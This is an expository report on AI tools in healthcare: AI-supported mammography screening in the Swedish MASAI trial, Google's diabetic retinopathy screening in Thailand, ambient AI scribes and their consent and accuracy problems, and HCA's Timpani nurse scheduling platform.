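| | AI with the new reading rule | Standard double reading |
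| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The AI group had 29% more cancers detected per woman screened, with only seven more false alarms and 44% fewer readings.

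The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, those that appear between screenings, because they tend to be more aggressive and include cancers that radiologists missed. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI-supported screening therefore met the researchers' criterion, but the trial does not show that it reduces interval cancers.

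Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, it should have had about 76 fewer. Most of them would probably have surfaced at the next screening or later, and finding them early may still help. But some might never have harmed the woman, in which case she was treated unnecessarily. Hernström and colleagues give some reassurance, since 53 of the 76 were invasive and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. However, more than half of the extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. The trial's outcomes did not include deaths from breast cancer.

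The radiologists knew which group they were reading and may have read one more carefully than the other. However, they rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so they could not pick the one they preferred.

### Where the labour saving comes from

The number of readings follows almost entirely from the reading rule. Each consensus meeting counts as two readings, because two radiologists attend.

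Standard group: (2 × 52,872) + (2 × 1,958 meetings) = 109,660

AI group: 53,043 + 3,800 second readings for a score of 10 + 368 second readings for lack of a score + (2 × 2,023 meetings) = 61,257

Both totals are within 35 readings of the published figures. If the AI had scored every mammogram but two radiologists had read each one, the AI group would have needed about 110,100 readings, and the programme would have saved no readings. If one radiologist had read each mammogram without any AI, the AI group would have needed about 57,100 readings, 48% fewer than the standard group.

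So a hospital could save slightly more labour by dropping the second reader, without buying any software. But it would probably find fewer cancers. A loss of 0.44 per 1,000 women would mean about 23 fewer cancers found in a group of this size. The AI picked out the 7% of mammograms where a second reading was most worthwhile, and helped radiologists find cancers they might otherwise have missed.

A Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues describe comes close to testing AI without the new reading rule. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, with AI support. They found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in a matched group from earlier years, but the number of readings did not fall. This suggests that MASAI found more cancers because of the AI's scores and marks, and saved labour because of the reading rule. The AI and the rule also seem to complement each other, because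 single reading is much safer with AI. These conclusions rely on comparisons across countries and study designs, because MASAI introduced the AI and the rule together.

At 50 mammograms an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, 48,444 fewer readings would save about 970 hours. The trial counted readings rather than hours. The real saving may be smaller because the second readings it removed were mostly of normal-looking mammograms, which are probably the quickest to read.

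Connecting the AI software to a hospital's IT systems would not by itself save radiologists any time. The hospital would also have to set up separate worklists for single and double reading, decide who may read alone, and monitor whether recalls or detected cancers fall. The software itself may be easy to set up. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that there is "a rather low bar to get started", since in principle a hospital only has to connect it to its existing IT systems.

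Studies in Denmark and Germany found similar results, but neither randomised women, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain in detection. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Denmark's programme cut reading by 33.5% while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings. In the German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, with almost no difference in recalls. MASAI's results come from a single reading unit with one make of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Less experienced radiologists might do worse when reading alone.

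### Google's eye screening tool in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but it had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). To meet that target, each specialist would have had to review about 13,500 patients a year.

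*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses took the photographs and sent them to a specialist elsewhere. They usually emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and got results one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent worrying ones by instant message and typically got an answer within days. Most nurses felt able to spot the disease but not to judge its severity. The whole process could take up to ten weeks, whereas Google's tool could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

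Beede and colleagues visited 11 clinics over eight months, watching nurses use the tool and interviewing them. They studied an early version, but the problems they found came as much from the clinics as from the model.

Google had designed the tool to reject poor photographs rather than risk a wrong answer. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad lighting, and the tool rejected more than a fifth of the images. The tool also had to upload each photograph, and several clinics had slow internet. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning, and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

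The most serious problem was the study protocol's rule that patients whose photographs were rejected were automatically referred to an eye specialist, which meant going to another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected photograph, and they sometimes wasted time trying to retake or edit it.

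The Google team then changed the rule so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs together with the patient's medical records and decided whether a referral was necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Suppose the tool rejects the photographs of 200 out of 1,000 patients, and 20 of those 200 need to see a specialist. Under the new rule, only those 20 would have to travel, instead of all 200. Specialists would have to review 200 sets of photographs, far fewer than the 1,000 they would have reviewed before the tool was introduced.

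These numbers are invented, and Beede does not report how many journeys the new rule prevented. The clinics could also have improved their lighting, or Google could have trained the model to handle darker images. But changing the rule required no new equipment or model, and specialists already knew how to review photographs remotely.

The AI tools in MASAI and the Thai clinics sometimes gave no result. When this happened in Sweden, two radiologists read the image as they always had, whereas in Thailand the patient had to travel. The two settings differed in more than their rules. The Swedish programme had uniform equipment and almost no unscored images, while the Thai clinics often had bad lighting or slow connections, and the tool rejected more than a fifth of their images. Even so, the Thai protocol could have included specialist review from the start.

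Several nurses told Beede and colleagues that physicians dismissed their readings. These nurses hoped the AI's results would prove them right. Beede writes that the tool could help nurses identify disease with confidence and refer patients sooner.

### What happened after the field study

The tool was accurate in Thai clinics despite these problems. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested it on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. It detected 91.4% of cases that threatened the patient's sight, compared with 84.8% for the retinal specialists who checked the same photographs. It was about as good as the specialists at recognising patients without such disease.

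Specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the study's workflow could not reduce the number of images they read. The workflow also led to referrals for 31.5% of patients, because of eye disease, poor eyesight or unusable photographs. A health system that expanded this kind of screening would need enough eye clinics to see the patients it referred.

Google has since expanded the programme. In 2025, Nation Thailand's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* reported a plan to screen about a million people in Thailand over ten years. Hassidim and Chou (2026) say in *Google Research at The Check Up* that the tool has provided more than a million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia, with results in as little as two minutes. The tool can therefore run in many clinics, but these figures don't include how many patients went on to receive treatment.

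The best evidence that a faster result changes what patients do comes from Rwanda. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for this disease, researchers there used AI to identify 275 patients who needed a referral, then randomly assigned each to get the result immediately or after a person had graded the photographs. Of the patients told immediately, 51.5% attended their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited (p = 0.048).

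The difference probably came from telling patients their results while they were still at the clinic. Better detection cannot explain it, because the AI had flagged everyone in the trial. A human grader available during the visit might provide some of the same benefit, but Thailand could hardly have arranged that with 200 specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nearly half of the patients who heard immediately still did not attend, so a fast and accurate result is not enough if the next clinic is far away.

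### Why good advice may not improve decisions

MASAI's radiologists saw the AI's scores and found more cancers. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) tested whether showing radiologists an accurate prediction generally helps them. They had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays, and varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history.

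The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, while the clinical history did. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and made decisions worse when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes that explain this. One is that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. A radiologist who thinks there is a 20% chance of disease might raise that estimate only to 30% after seeing an AI prediction of 80%, even if the AI is usually more accurate.

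Radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came largely from the same image. In an invented case, a patient has a 10% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it:

odds after seeing the shadow = 1/9 × 6 = 2/3, a probability of 40%

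The AI then flags the same shadow. If it has noticed nothing else, the probability should stay at 40%. A radiologist who counts the flag as new evidence multiplies by six again:

odds after counting the shadow twice = 2/3 × 6 = 4, a probability of 80%

The patient may then have unnecessary tests because the radiologist and the AI detected the same thing. The two mistakes have different effects, and a more accurate model does not necessarily correct either.

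Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

MASAI involved a different task, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with this. Its radiologists were looking for one disease, and the AI marked where to look, so they could check its suggestion against the image much more easily than they could check a bare probability. Lång and colleagues also intended the risk scores to influence radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on mammograms scored as low-risk and miss fewer cancers on those scored as high-risk.

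Radiologists may also have improved with practice. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, radiologists found about 20% more cancers in the AI group than in the standard group. Subtracting those women from the full results gives detection rates for the last 26,000 of about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 4.6 in the standard group, a difference of more than 50%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use and trust the AI. Chance probably explains part of the larger difference, because the standard group's rate also fell, from 5.1 to 4.6. But a short experiment may well underestimate how much AI can help radiologists after months of feedback on their own patients.

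### Dividing cases between radiologists and AI

MASAI's results by risk score show what a hospital would gain or lose by moving the boundary. The figures cover the AI group among the first 80,000 women, and the last column assumes 50 readings an hour.

| AI risk score | Women | Cancers found | Radiologists per mammogram | Reading time per cancer found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 1 | about 100 hours |
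| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 1 | about 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 2 | about half an hour |

A radiologist who read 5,000 mammograms a year from the lowest group would find about one cancer. If the AI handled that group without a radiologist, the number of readings would fall by another two-thirds, from 46,345 to about 15,900. The programme would miss at most six of the 244 cancers and would still find more than the 203 found in the standard group.

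This is a strong argument for letting the AI clear the lowest-risk mammograms without a radiologist. It also fits the conclusion of Agarwal and colleagues, since these are the cases where the AI is most confident. A hospital could still have a radiologist read the mammograms of women who report a lump or another symptom, because some of the six cancers may have been found through symptoms.

But there are good reasons to move carefully. If no radiologist looked at three-quarters of mammograms, a fault in the model could go unnoticed until women returned with cancer. A hospital could limit this risk by having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared mammograms, but with one cancer per 5,000, a small sample would reveal only gross errors. Lång and colleagues also point to unresolved legal questions about using AI as the only reader, and to the danger that radiologists will come to rely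 on it too much.

Another option is to hide the AI's result until radiologists have formed their own opinions. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had found anything. This keeps the AI from influencing the first two readings and gives the hospital a separate assessment. But it adds work, so it would suit a programme that wants to find more cancers and has enough radiologists.

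Whichever rule a hospital chooses, it has to check the threshold on its own patients. The vendor had set up MASAI's system so that about 10% of mammograms would score 10, but only 7.2% did. At 10%, the trial would have needed about 1,500 more second readings. A software update could shift the scores again and change how many women get a second reader. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that they could test new versions of the AI against the known cancers. A hospital with a similar archive could test each update before using it to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram.

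## AI note-taking: consent, data use and sign-off

An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinician's note. Like the AI in Sweden's breast screening trial, it can reduce staff workload. But the conversation is private and an outside company usually processes the recording, so data governance matters more here than with most other hospital tools.

### From the conversation to the signed note

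The clinician tells the patient about the AI scribe and starts recording, often on a phone. Speech recognition software turns the audio into a transcript. A language model condenses the transcript into a note, usually following a template, and may also draft a letter or suggest billing codes. The clinician corrects and signs the note, which then becomes part of the patient's record.

The speech software may get a drug's name wrong, or the language model may misinterpret an accurate transcript. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that scribing tools could record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis, so "my sister worries it's asthma" might become "asthma". It also warns that the tools may be less accurate for people with some accents and speech disorders.

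Consent rules vary by place. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* does not require explicit consent when the scribe is used for the patient's own care. Clinicians must still tell patients at the start of the session, and can't use the scribe if the patient refuses. The guidance dates from April 2026, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). In the US, 11 states require everyone's consent to record a conversation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI lawsuit highlights importance of patient consent*.

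Asking patients for consent seems to limit the use of AI note-taking only slightly. In a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), fewer than 10% of patients declined, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Clinicians must still be able to write their own notes for those patients and whenever the tool is down.

### Lawsuits over recording

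Several US health systems face lawsuits from patients who say they were recorded without being asked. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) describes a proposed class action in San Diego over an AI scribe made by Abridge. The plaintiff discovered the recording when he read the notes from his July appointment, according to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* (Becker's Hospital Review). The complaint also alleges that Sharp's records falsely stated that patients had consented. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, lists a second California case, *Stewart v. Kurien*, with the same allegation.

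EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* notes that Abridge's website gives clinicians a script for asking permission. If the patients who are suing are right, the health systems lacked a workflow to make sure clinicians used it.

The Sharp case was still open in April 2026. That month, patients filed a similar federal suit against two more Californian systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, according to TechTarget. In November, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported a class action under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, and another family sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. None of the reports on these cases mentions a ruling on whether the consent was valid.

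A judge in Washington state found that patients have no right to audio from ambient AI recordings because it is like a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association article *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. In England, patients can request a copy of the recording for as long as it exists.

### What the contract has to settle

Consent covers what the patient has agreed to, but the hospital's contract largely determines what the vendor does with the recording afterwards.

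The first term is retention. NHS England's data guidance says a hospital could delete the audio and transcript once a clinician has approved the note, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. The vendor should then delete its copies too. Deletion protects privacy but destroys the best evidence of what the patient and clinician said. The Swedish researchers planned to keep their mammograms to test new versions of the AI, and a hospital that deletes all its audio can't test new versions of a scribe in this way. Keeping a small random sample for a few months, with patients' knowledge, would be a reasonable compromise.

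Training AI on patient data is probably the most contentious term, because real consultations are valuable to a company that wants to improve its product. NHS England tells hospitals to ensure that vendors use patient data only for that patient's care. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports the claim in the Dayton lawsuit that recordings went to Abridge's servers and helped to improve its products, in some cases without parents knowing. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

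A vendor may also rent its servers or its language model from other companies. A promise not to train on patients' conversations protects patients much less if it doesn't bind these subcontractors. The contract should name everyone who receives the data and apply the same limits to them. Under English data guidance, hospitals should document each party's role, especially which one is the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how the data are used. The hospital should be the controller, but a vendor that makes a significant share of those decisions may become a joint controller, with legal duties of its own.

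The hospital also needs the right to check that the vendor keeps its promises, and it needs warning before the model changes. In a letter to hospital leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England asks for contracts that let them audit compliance and manage changes in what the product does, including those caused by model updates. An update might make notes shorter and less complete, or add treatment suggestions that nobody at the hospital has approved.

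### CommonSpirit drops a vendor

*Avoiding Missteps*, an article from the American Hospital Association, reports that CommonSpirit Health, a US system with 150 hospitals, was renegotiating its scribe contract when the vendor could not meet its requirements on the use of patient data. CommonSpirit dropped the vendor, according to Daniel Barchi, its chief information officer. A 25-member committee covering technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance made the decision. The article doesn't name the vendor or say which use of the data was at issue.

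The committee has also rejected 17 proposed uses of AI, while CommonSpirit has 260 active tools. If each tool began as one proposal, the committee turned down about one in 16. HealthLeaders reports that proposals first go through data management and patient advisory councils, which may keep that share low by stopping or improving the weaker ones. The committee meets every two weeks, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI at CommonSpirit*, so it can review proposals without long delays.

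By CommonSpirit's own account, a committee used its authority against a supplier the hospitals already had, which is harder than rejecting a new one because clinicians have to change tools. The account doesn't show that patients' data are safer as a result. A vendor has good reason to take a 150-hospital customer seriously, but a single small hospital might have to accept the standard contract or do without a scribe.

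### What the trials measured

Two randomised trials published in 2025 provide the best evidence on time and burnout. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, assigned UCLA physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual practice. In the other trial, clinicians at UW Health in Wisconsin started using a scribe in three waves of 22, and those still waiting served as the comparison group (UW Health, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*). The UW Health results below come from a review, *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*.

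| | UCLA | Wisconsin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 238 physicians in 14 specialties | 66 physicians and other practitioners |
| Length | Two months | 24 weeks |
| Scribe | DAX Copilot or Nabla | Abridge |
| Documentation time | Nabla: 9.5% less per note; DAX: no significant change | About 22 minutes less per day |
| Exhaustion score | DAX: down 0.32; Nabla: down 0.23 (not significant) | Down 0.44, including disengagement from other people |

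The UCLA exhaustion scale runs from 0 to 4, so these improvements are modest but worthwhile. However, participants knew whether they had a scribe, and people who expect relief may report it. The UCLA documentation times are more reliable because they come from computer logs. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the Wisconsin trial had no funding from the vendor.

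In the UCLA study, physicians using the Nabla scribe cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, while those without a scribe cut theirs by 18, a difference of 23 seconds. This small difference may understate the saving per use, because physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the average covers all their notes and the whole saving came from those visits, Nabla saved about 78 seconds in each one.

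Use varied widely elsewhere too. At Mass General Brigham, *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* found that 35% of 264 clinicians used AI drafts in under a quarter of their visits, while 31% used them in at least three-quarters. In one emergency department covered by the review, a tenth of the users accounted for 70.5% of the visits with a scribe. Use was concentrated in less urgent visits and visits without an interpreter, which are probably easier to transcribe.

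A much larger, non-randomised study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, of whom 1,809 received an AI scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation and 13 fewer minutes in the health record overall. Clinicians who used it for at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation, though they may have been the clinicians it suited best.

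Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* says only 32% of users reached that level. This figure counts 452 clinicians with unknown usage as light users. Among clinicians with known usage, the share was 43%.

Before-and-after surveys show larger improvements. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days. The study had no comparison group, so some of the drop could reflect enthusiasm for a new tool or a quieter month. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, rates the certainty of the evidence on time savings as low.

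### Who gets the saved minutes

An AI scribe can free a few minutes, but managers have a large say in how that time is used. *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026) reports that an evaluation for the NHS of more than 17,000 patient encounters found that appointments became 8.2% shorter. In a clinic with 13 appointments of 15 minutes, that would free 16 minutes. A manager could add a fourteenth patient, or leave the time free for the clinician to rest or finish on time.

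US hospitals often charge by the visit, so they have a financial reason to add patients. PHTI's *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) says AI scribes could allow more visits or increase the revenue from each one. A fuller note can support a higher charge for the same visit, so billing could rise even if clinicians see no extra patients.

NHS England plans to use AI note-taking in outpatient clinics to make room for more appointments. Its adoption guidance also describes how City Health Care Partnership instead set aside the time saved for staff education and training.

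Rotenstein and colleagues found that clinicians with a scribe delivered 0.49 more visits a week than would otherwise be expected. Visits fell in both groups, but by less among those with a scribe. The extra revenue came to about $167 per clinician per month, or roughly $79 for each additional visit. This is no more than an ordinary office visit might bring in, so the gain probably came from seeing more patients rather than charging more for each. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

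The study did not measure burnout or how clinicians reallocated their time, as The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* notes. It also did not compare clinics whose managers added appointments with those whose managers did not. The reduction in exhaustion in the two trials might not last if managers later filled the saved time with patients. A hospital could test this by giving every clinic the scribe and randomly choosing which ones add an appointment.

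### Whom NHS England makes responsible

Under NHS England's data guidance, the person using the scribe is "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what enters the record. Clinicians must check every draft soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and correct any mistakes before saving it.

Hospitals must also appoint a clinical safety officer, train staff, audit notes and keep their own monitoring data instead of relying on the vendor's. The July 2026 letter asks boards to make sure incident reporting works and lines of accountability are clear. The hospital may end up liable if nobody else is.

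These duties matter more because outside checks are limited. The letter, which the UK's medical device regulator co-signed, says that some scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. NHS England's earlier guidance said that AI summarisation would probably make a product a medical device. NHS England keeps a national register of scribes, but suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

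Clinician review is therefore part of the case for regulating these products lightly. This is reasonable if clinicians catch most of the serious errors. But clinicians control only how carefully they read the notes, while the hospital chooses the product and decides how much time clinicians have for review.

### Is a signature enough?

In August 2026, Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, warned that errors made by AI scribes were getting into NHS records. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several. One patient was told they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage, because the scribe had dropped the word "null" from a test result. Another note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. It was often patients who noticed the errors.

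A doctor who read the second note carefully should have caught the mistake. The Californian lawsuits allege that notes falsely said patients had consented to being recorded. If so, those errors should have been even easier to spot, because a clinician knows whether they asked for permission.

These cases show that errors can remain in signed notes, but neither they nor the trials establish how often. UCLA physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. The ratings can reflect only errors that physicians noticed, so a low rating could mean that the scribe was accurate or that physicians read its notes carelessly. The most common problems were omissions and wrong pronouns. Omissions are particularly hard to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong, and a clinician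 who signs ten notes at the end of the day may not remember what is missing.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians review and edit AI drafts before accepting them. The review of emergency medicine describes a pilot with 710 visits, in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes on an adult patient's note with an AI scribe, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human one, and wrote more of the note themselves when using the AI. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, which used simulated consultations, documentation fell from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2%, even though clinicians spent time reviewing and editing the drafts. But time spent on a draft is a poor measure of how many errors the clinician found.

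Even careful reading would miss many errors in a large hospital. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a clinician signs 20 AI-drafted notes a day, one draft in 20 contains a serious error, and the clinician catches 80% of these errors. The clinician would then miss one serious error in each five-day week. With 500 such clinicians, 500 serious errors would enter the hospital's records every week. Clinicians also make mistakes in notes they write themselves, so an AI scribe could still be an improvement.

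A signature establishes who is responsible for the note, but it is weak evidence that anyone checked it properly. A hospital could test its review process by comparing a sample of signed notes with the recordings, or by running a training exercise in which clinicians correct drafts with planted errors. It could also show patients their notes promptly and make it easy for them to report mistakes. If an AI scribe saves 78 seconds per visit and a careful reading takes another minute, most of the saving is gone. Clinicians are less likely to read carefully if a manager has already filled the saved time with appointments.

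## Scheduling staff and managing beds

A clinician's time to check an AI-drafted note depends partly on how many colleagues are on shift and how many patients they share. Hospitals now use scheduling tools to propose which nurses should work each shift, and command centre software to help staff decide which patient gets the next free bed. A bad schedule affects every patient on the ward that night, even though neither tool chooses anyone's treatment. Scheduling also affects other AI tools. Duke's sepsis alerts, for example, depended on a rapid response nurse who was free to make phone calls.

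### From a forecast to a roster

HCA Healthcare, a US chain of 186 hospitals, developed a scheduling platform called Timpani with the software company Palantir. HCA's chief analytics officer says in *The ‘immediate value’ of AI at HCA* (Becker's Hospital Review) that nursing leaders had named staffing and scheduling as their biggest challenge.

Each nurse has a profile listing the roles they can perform and their scheduling preferences, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules*. Timpani combines these profiles with predicted patient numbers to generate a schedule for staff to review. HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) says the software takes thousands of inputs and runs millions of scenarios to find the best schedule for the unit.

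Which schedule the software chooses as best depends on the priorities managers set. Scheduling software generally has some rules it may never break, such as the licence a nurse needs for a particular unit, and others it may break for a penalty. For example, managers might set a penalty of 50 points for each unfilled shift and 10 points for each refused day off. The software chooses the schedule with the lowest total penalty, so it would refuse four requests for days off to fill one shift, but not six.

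Managers must also decide how much spare capacity to keep. Suppose a 32-bed ward needs one nurse for every four patients. For one night, the forecast gives a 20% chance that the ward will need five nurses, a 40% chance that it will need six, a 30% chance of seven and a 10% chance of eight.

| Nurses rostered | Chance of being short | Chance of having a nurse to spare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 80% | 0% |
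| 6 | 40% | 20% |
| 7 | 10% | 60% |
| 8 | 0% | 90% |

It makes sense to add a nurse if

chance the ward needs them × cost of being one nurse short > chance it does not × cost of one spare nurse

There is a 40% chance that the ward will need a seventh nurse and a 60% chance that it won't, so rostering one is worthwhile only if being a nurse short is more than 1.5 times as bad as having one to spare. For an eighth nurse, it must be more than nine times as bad. Two hospitals with the same software and forecast could therefore roster different numbers of nurses if they weigh shortages differently. A ward with six nurses would be short four times as often as a ward with seven.

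If the forecast is too low, a manager can borrow a nurse from another ward, pay overtime or give each nurse more patients. Timpani's phone app also notifies nurses when a unit needs extra help, so they can volunteer for a shift. If the forecast is too high, the hospital pays for nurses it doesn't need or moves them elsewhere.

### What nurses told the AI Now Institute

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) is a study of Timpani and other tools for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. It opens with a fictional nurse, Susan, who comes in for a shift she had asked not to work. All week she has been unable to find anyone with the power to override the scheduling system. Susan is a composite of several nurses' experiences, so her story is not evidence that any one nurse had such a week.

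*研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news summary from 格隆汇, reports on eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses. Nurses said that the scheduling tool Timpani had scheduled six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit severely short of staff. They also said hospitals often did not tell them what a new tool would change.

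All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, a union that is campaigning against Palantir. Wells and Park acknowledge that the sample is too small to show how common these problems are or to compare types of hospital. HCA replied that the opinions of 16 union members can't measure how well the software works, and that Timpani has saved nurse managers a lot of time.

HCA is probably right about how common the problem is. El Financiero's *IA 'esclaviza' a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports HCA's figure that more than 130 hospitals use Timpani, while National Nurses United says its affiliate represents nurses at 19 HCA hospitals. The complaints therefore probably come from a small minority of the hospitals that use the software. But a few nurses' accounts are enough to show that a problem can happen. A limit on consecutive shifts is one of the easiest rules to write into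 a scheduling program, so six shifts in a row suggests that nobody had set a strict limit or that somebody changed the schedule afterwards.

HCA says that Timpani met 98% of nurses' requests not to work on particular days, but doesn't say what the share was before Timpani. A 2% refusal rate could still lead to many complaints. About 7,000 staff used the platform daily in April 2025, and if each asked for three days off a month, 420 requests would be refused each month.

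*Leveraging data & technology for transformative healthcare solutions*, from the HCA affiliate HealthTrust, says nurse leaders used to need an average of 15 hours to plan a monthly schedule. Reducing that time is a real benefit, and one director told HCA that she now spends more time with staff and patients. But the time saved does not show whether wards have enough nurses.

HCA could answer that question fairly easily because it introduced Timpani in waves. It could compare overtime, unfilled shifts and patient falls at hospitals that had just started using Timpani with those at hospitals still waiting for it, much as Kaiser's researchers did for their alert programme.

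Wells and Park also dispute that hospitals face a shortage of nurses. They argue that hospitals understaff shifts to cut costs. If so, the software may be applying a budget that would leave wards short of nurses under any schedule, and a more accurate forecast would not help much.

### Who can change the schedule

HCA and National Nurses United disagree about who has authority over Timpani's schedules. Cardinal & Pine's *Asheville nurses protest AI software at NC’s Mission Hospital* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for an HCA hospital in North Carolina as saying that the tool "does not independently make scheduling decisions". The director who spoke to HCA had promised her team she would review schedules for errors. The union claims that Timpani moves staffing decisions from local managers to a central office in Nashville.

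Both could be partly right, because changing a schedule can mean different things. A local manager may be free to swap two nurses but need approval from above to add a third, because only that costs more. When the forecast is too low, swapping nurses doesn't help, so a manager who can review every schedule but can't add anyone can do little about understaffing, the problem nurses complain about most.

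A cardiac nurse in Asheville said Timpani often recommends "a skeleton crew" and overlooks nurses' specialised training. Her hospital doesn't use Timpani, so her account is second-hand. Nurses there see the name Timpani when their separate scheduling app, HCA Inspire, updates or shows an error, which may explain some of the confusion. The union treats the two as the same product, while the hospital says they are separate.

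The hospital's spokesperson also said that Timpani doesn't use patient data. She probably meant individual patients' records, since the AMA's *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care* says the platform takes expected patient demand into account. But software without individual records can estimate how many patients will come, not how sick each one is. In an intensive care unit where each nurse usually looks after two patients, 12 patients need six nurses. If four of those patients each need their own nurse, the unit needs eight.

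The best argument for letting nurses on the unit override a staffing tool is that they can see how sick the patients are. Nurses at one hospital demanded this authority in writing. National Nurses United reports that they were preparing to picket when managers issued a memo stating that only a registered nurse could make the final decision on the hours of nursing care needed. One of the nurses said they would still have to enforce the memo by refusing to pair a patient who needed one-to-one care with another. The hospital must also still find an extra nurse when the nurses on the unit decide that patients need more care.

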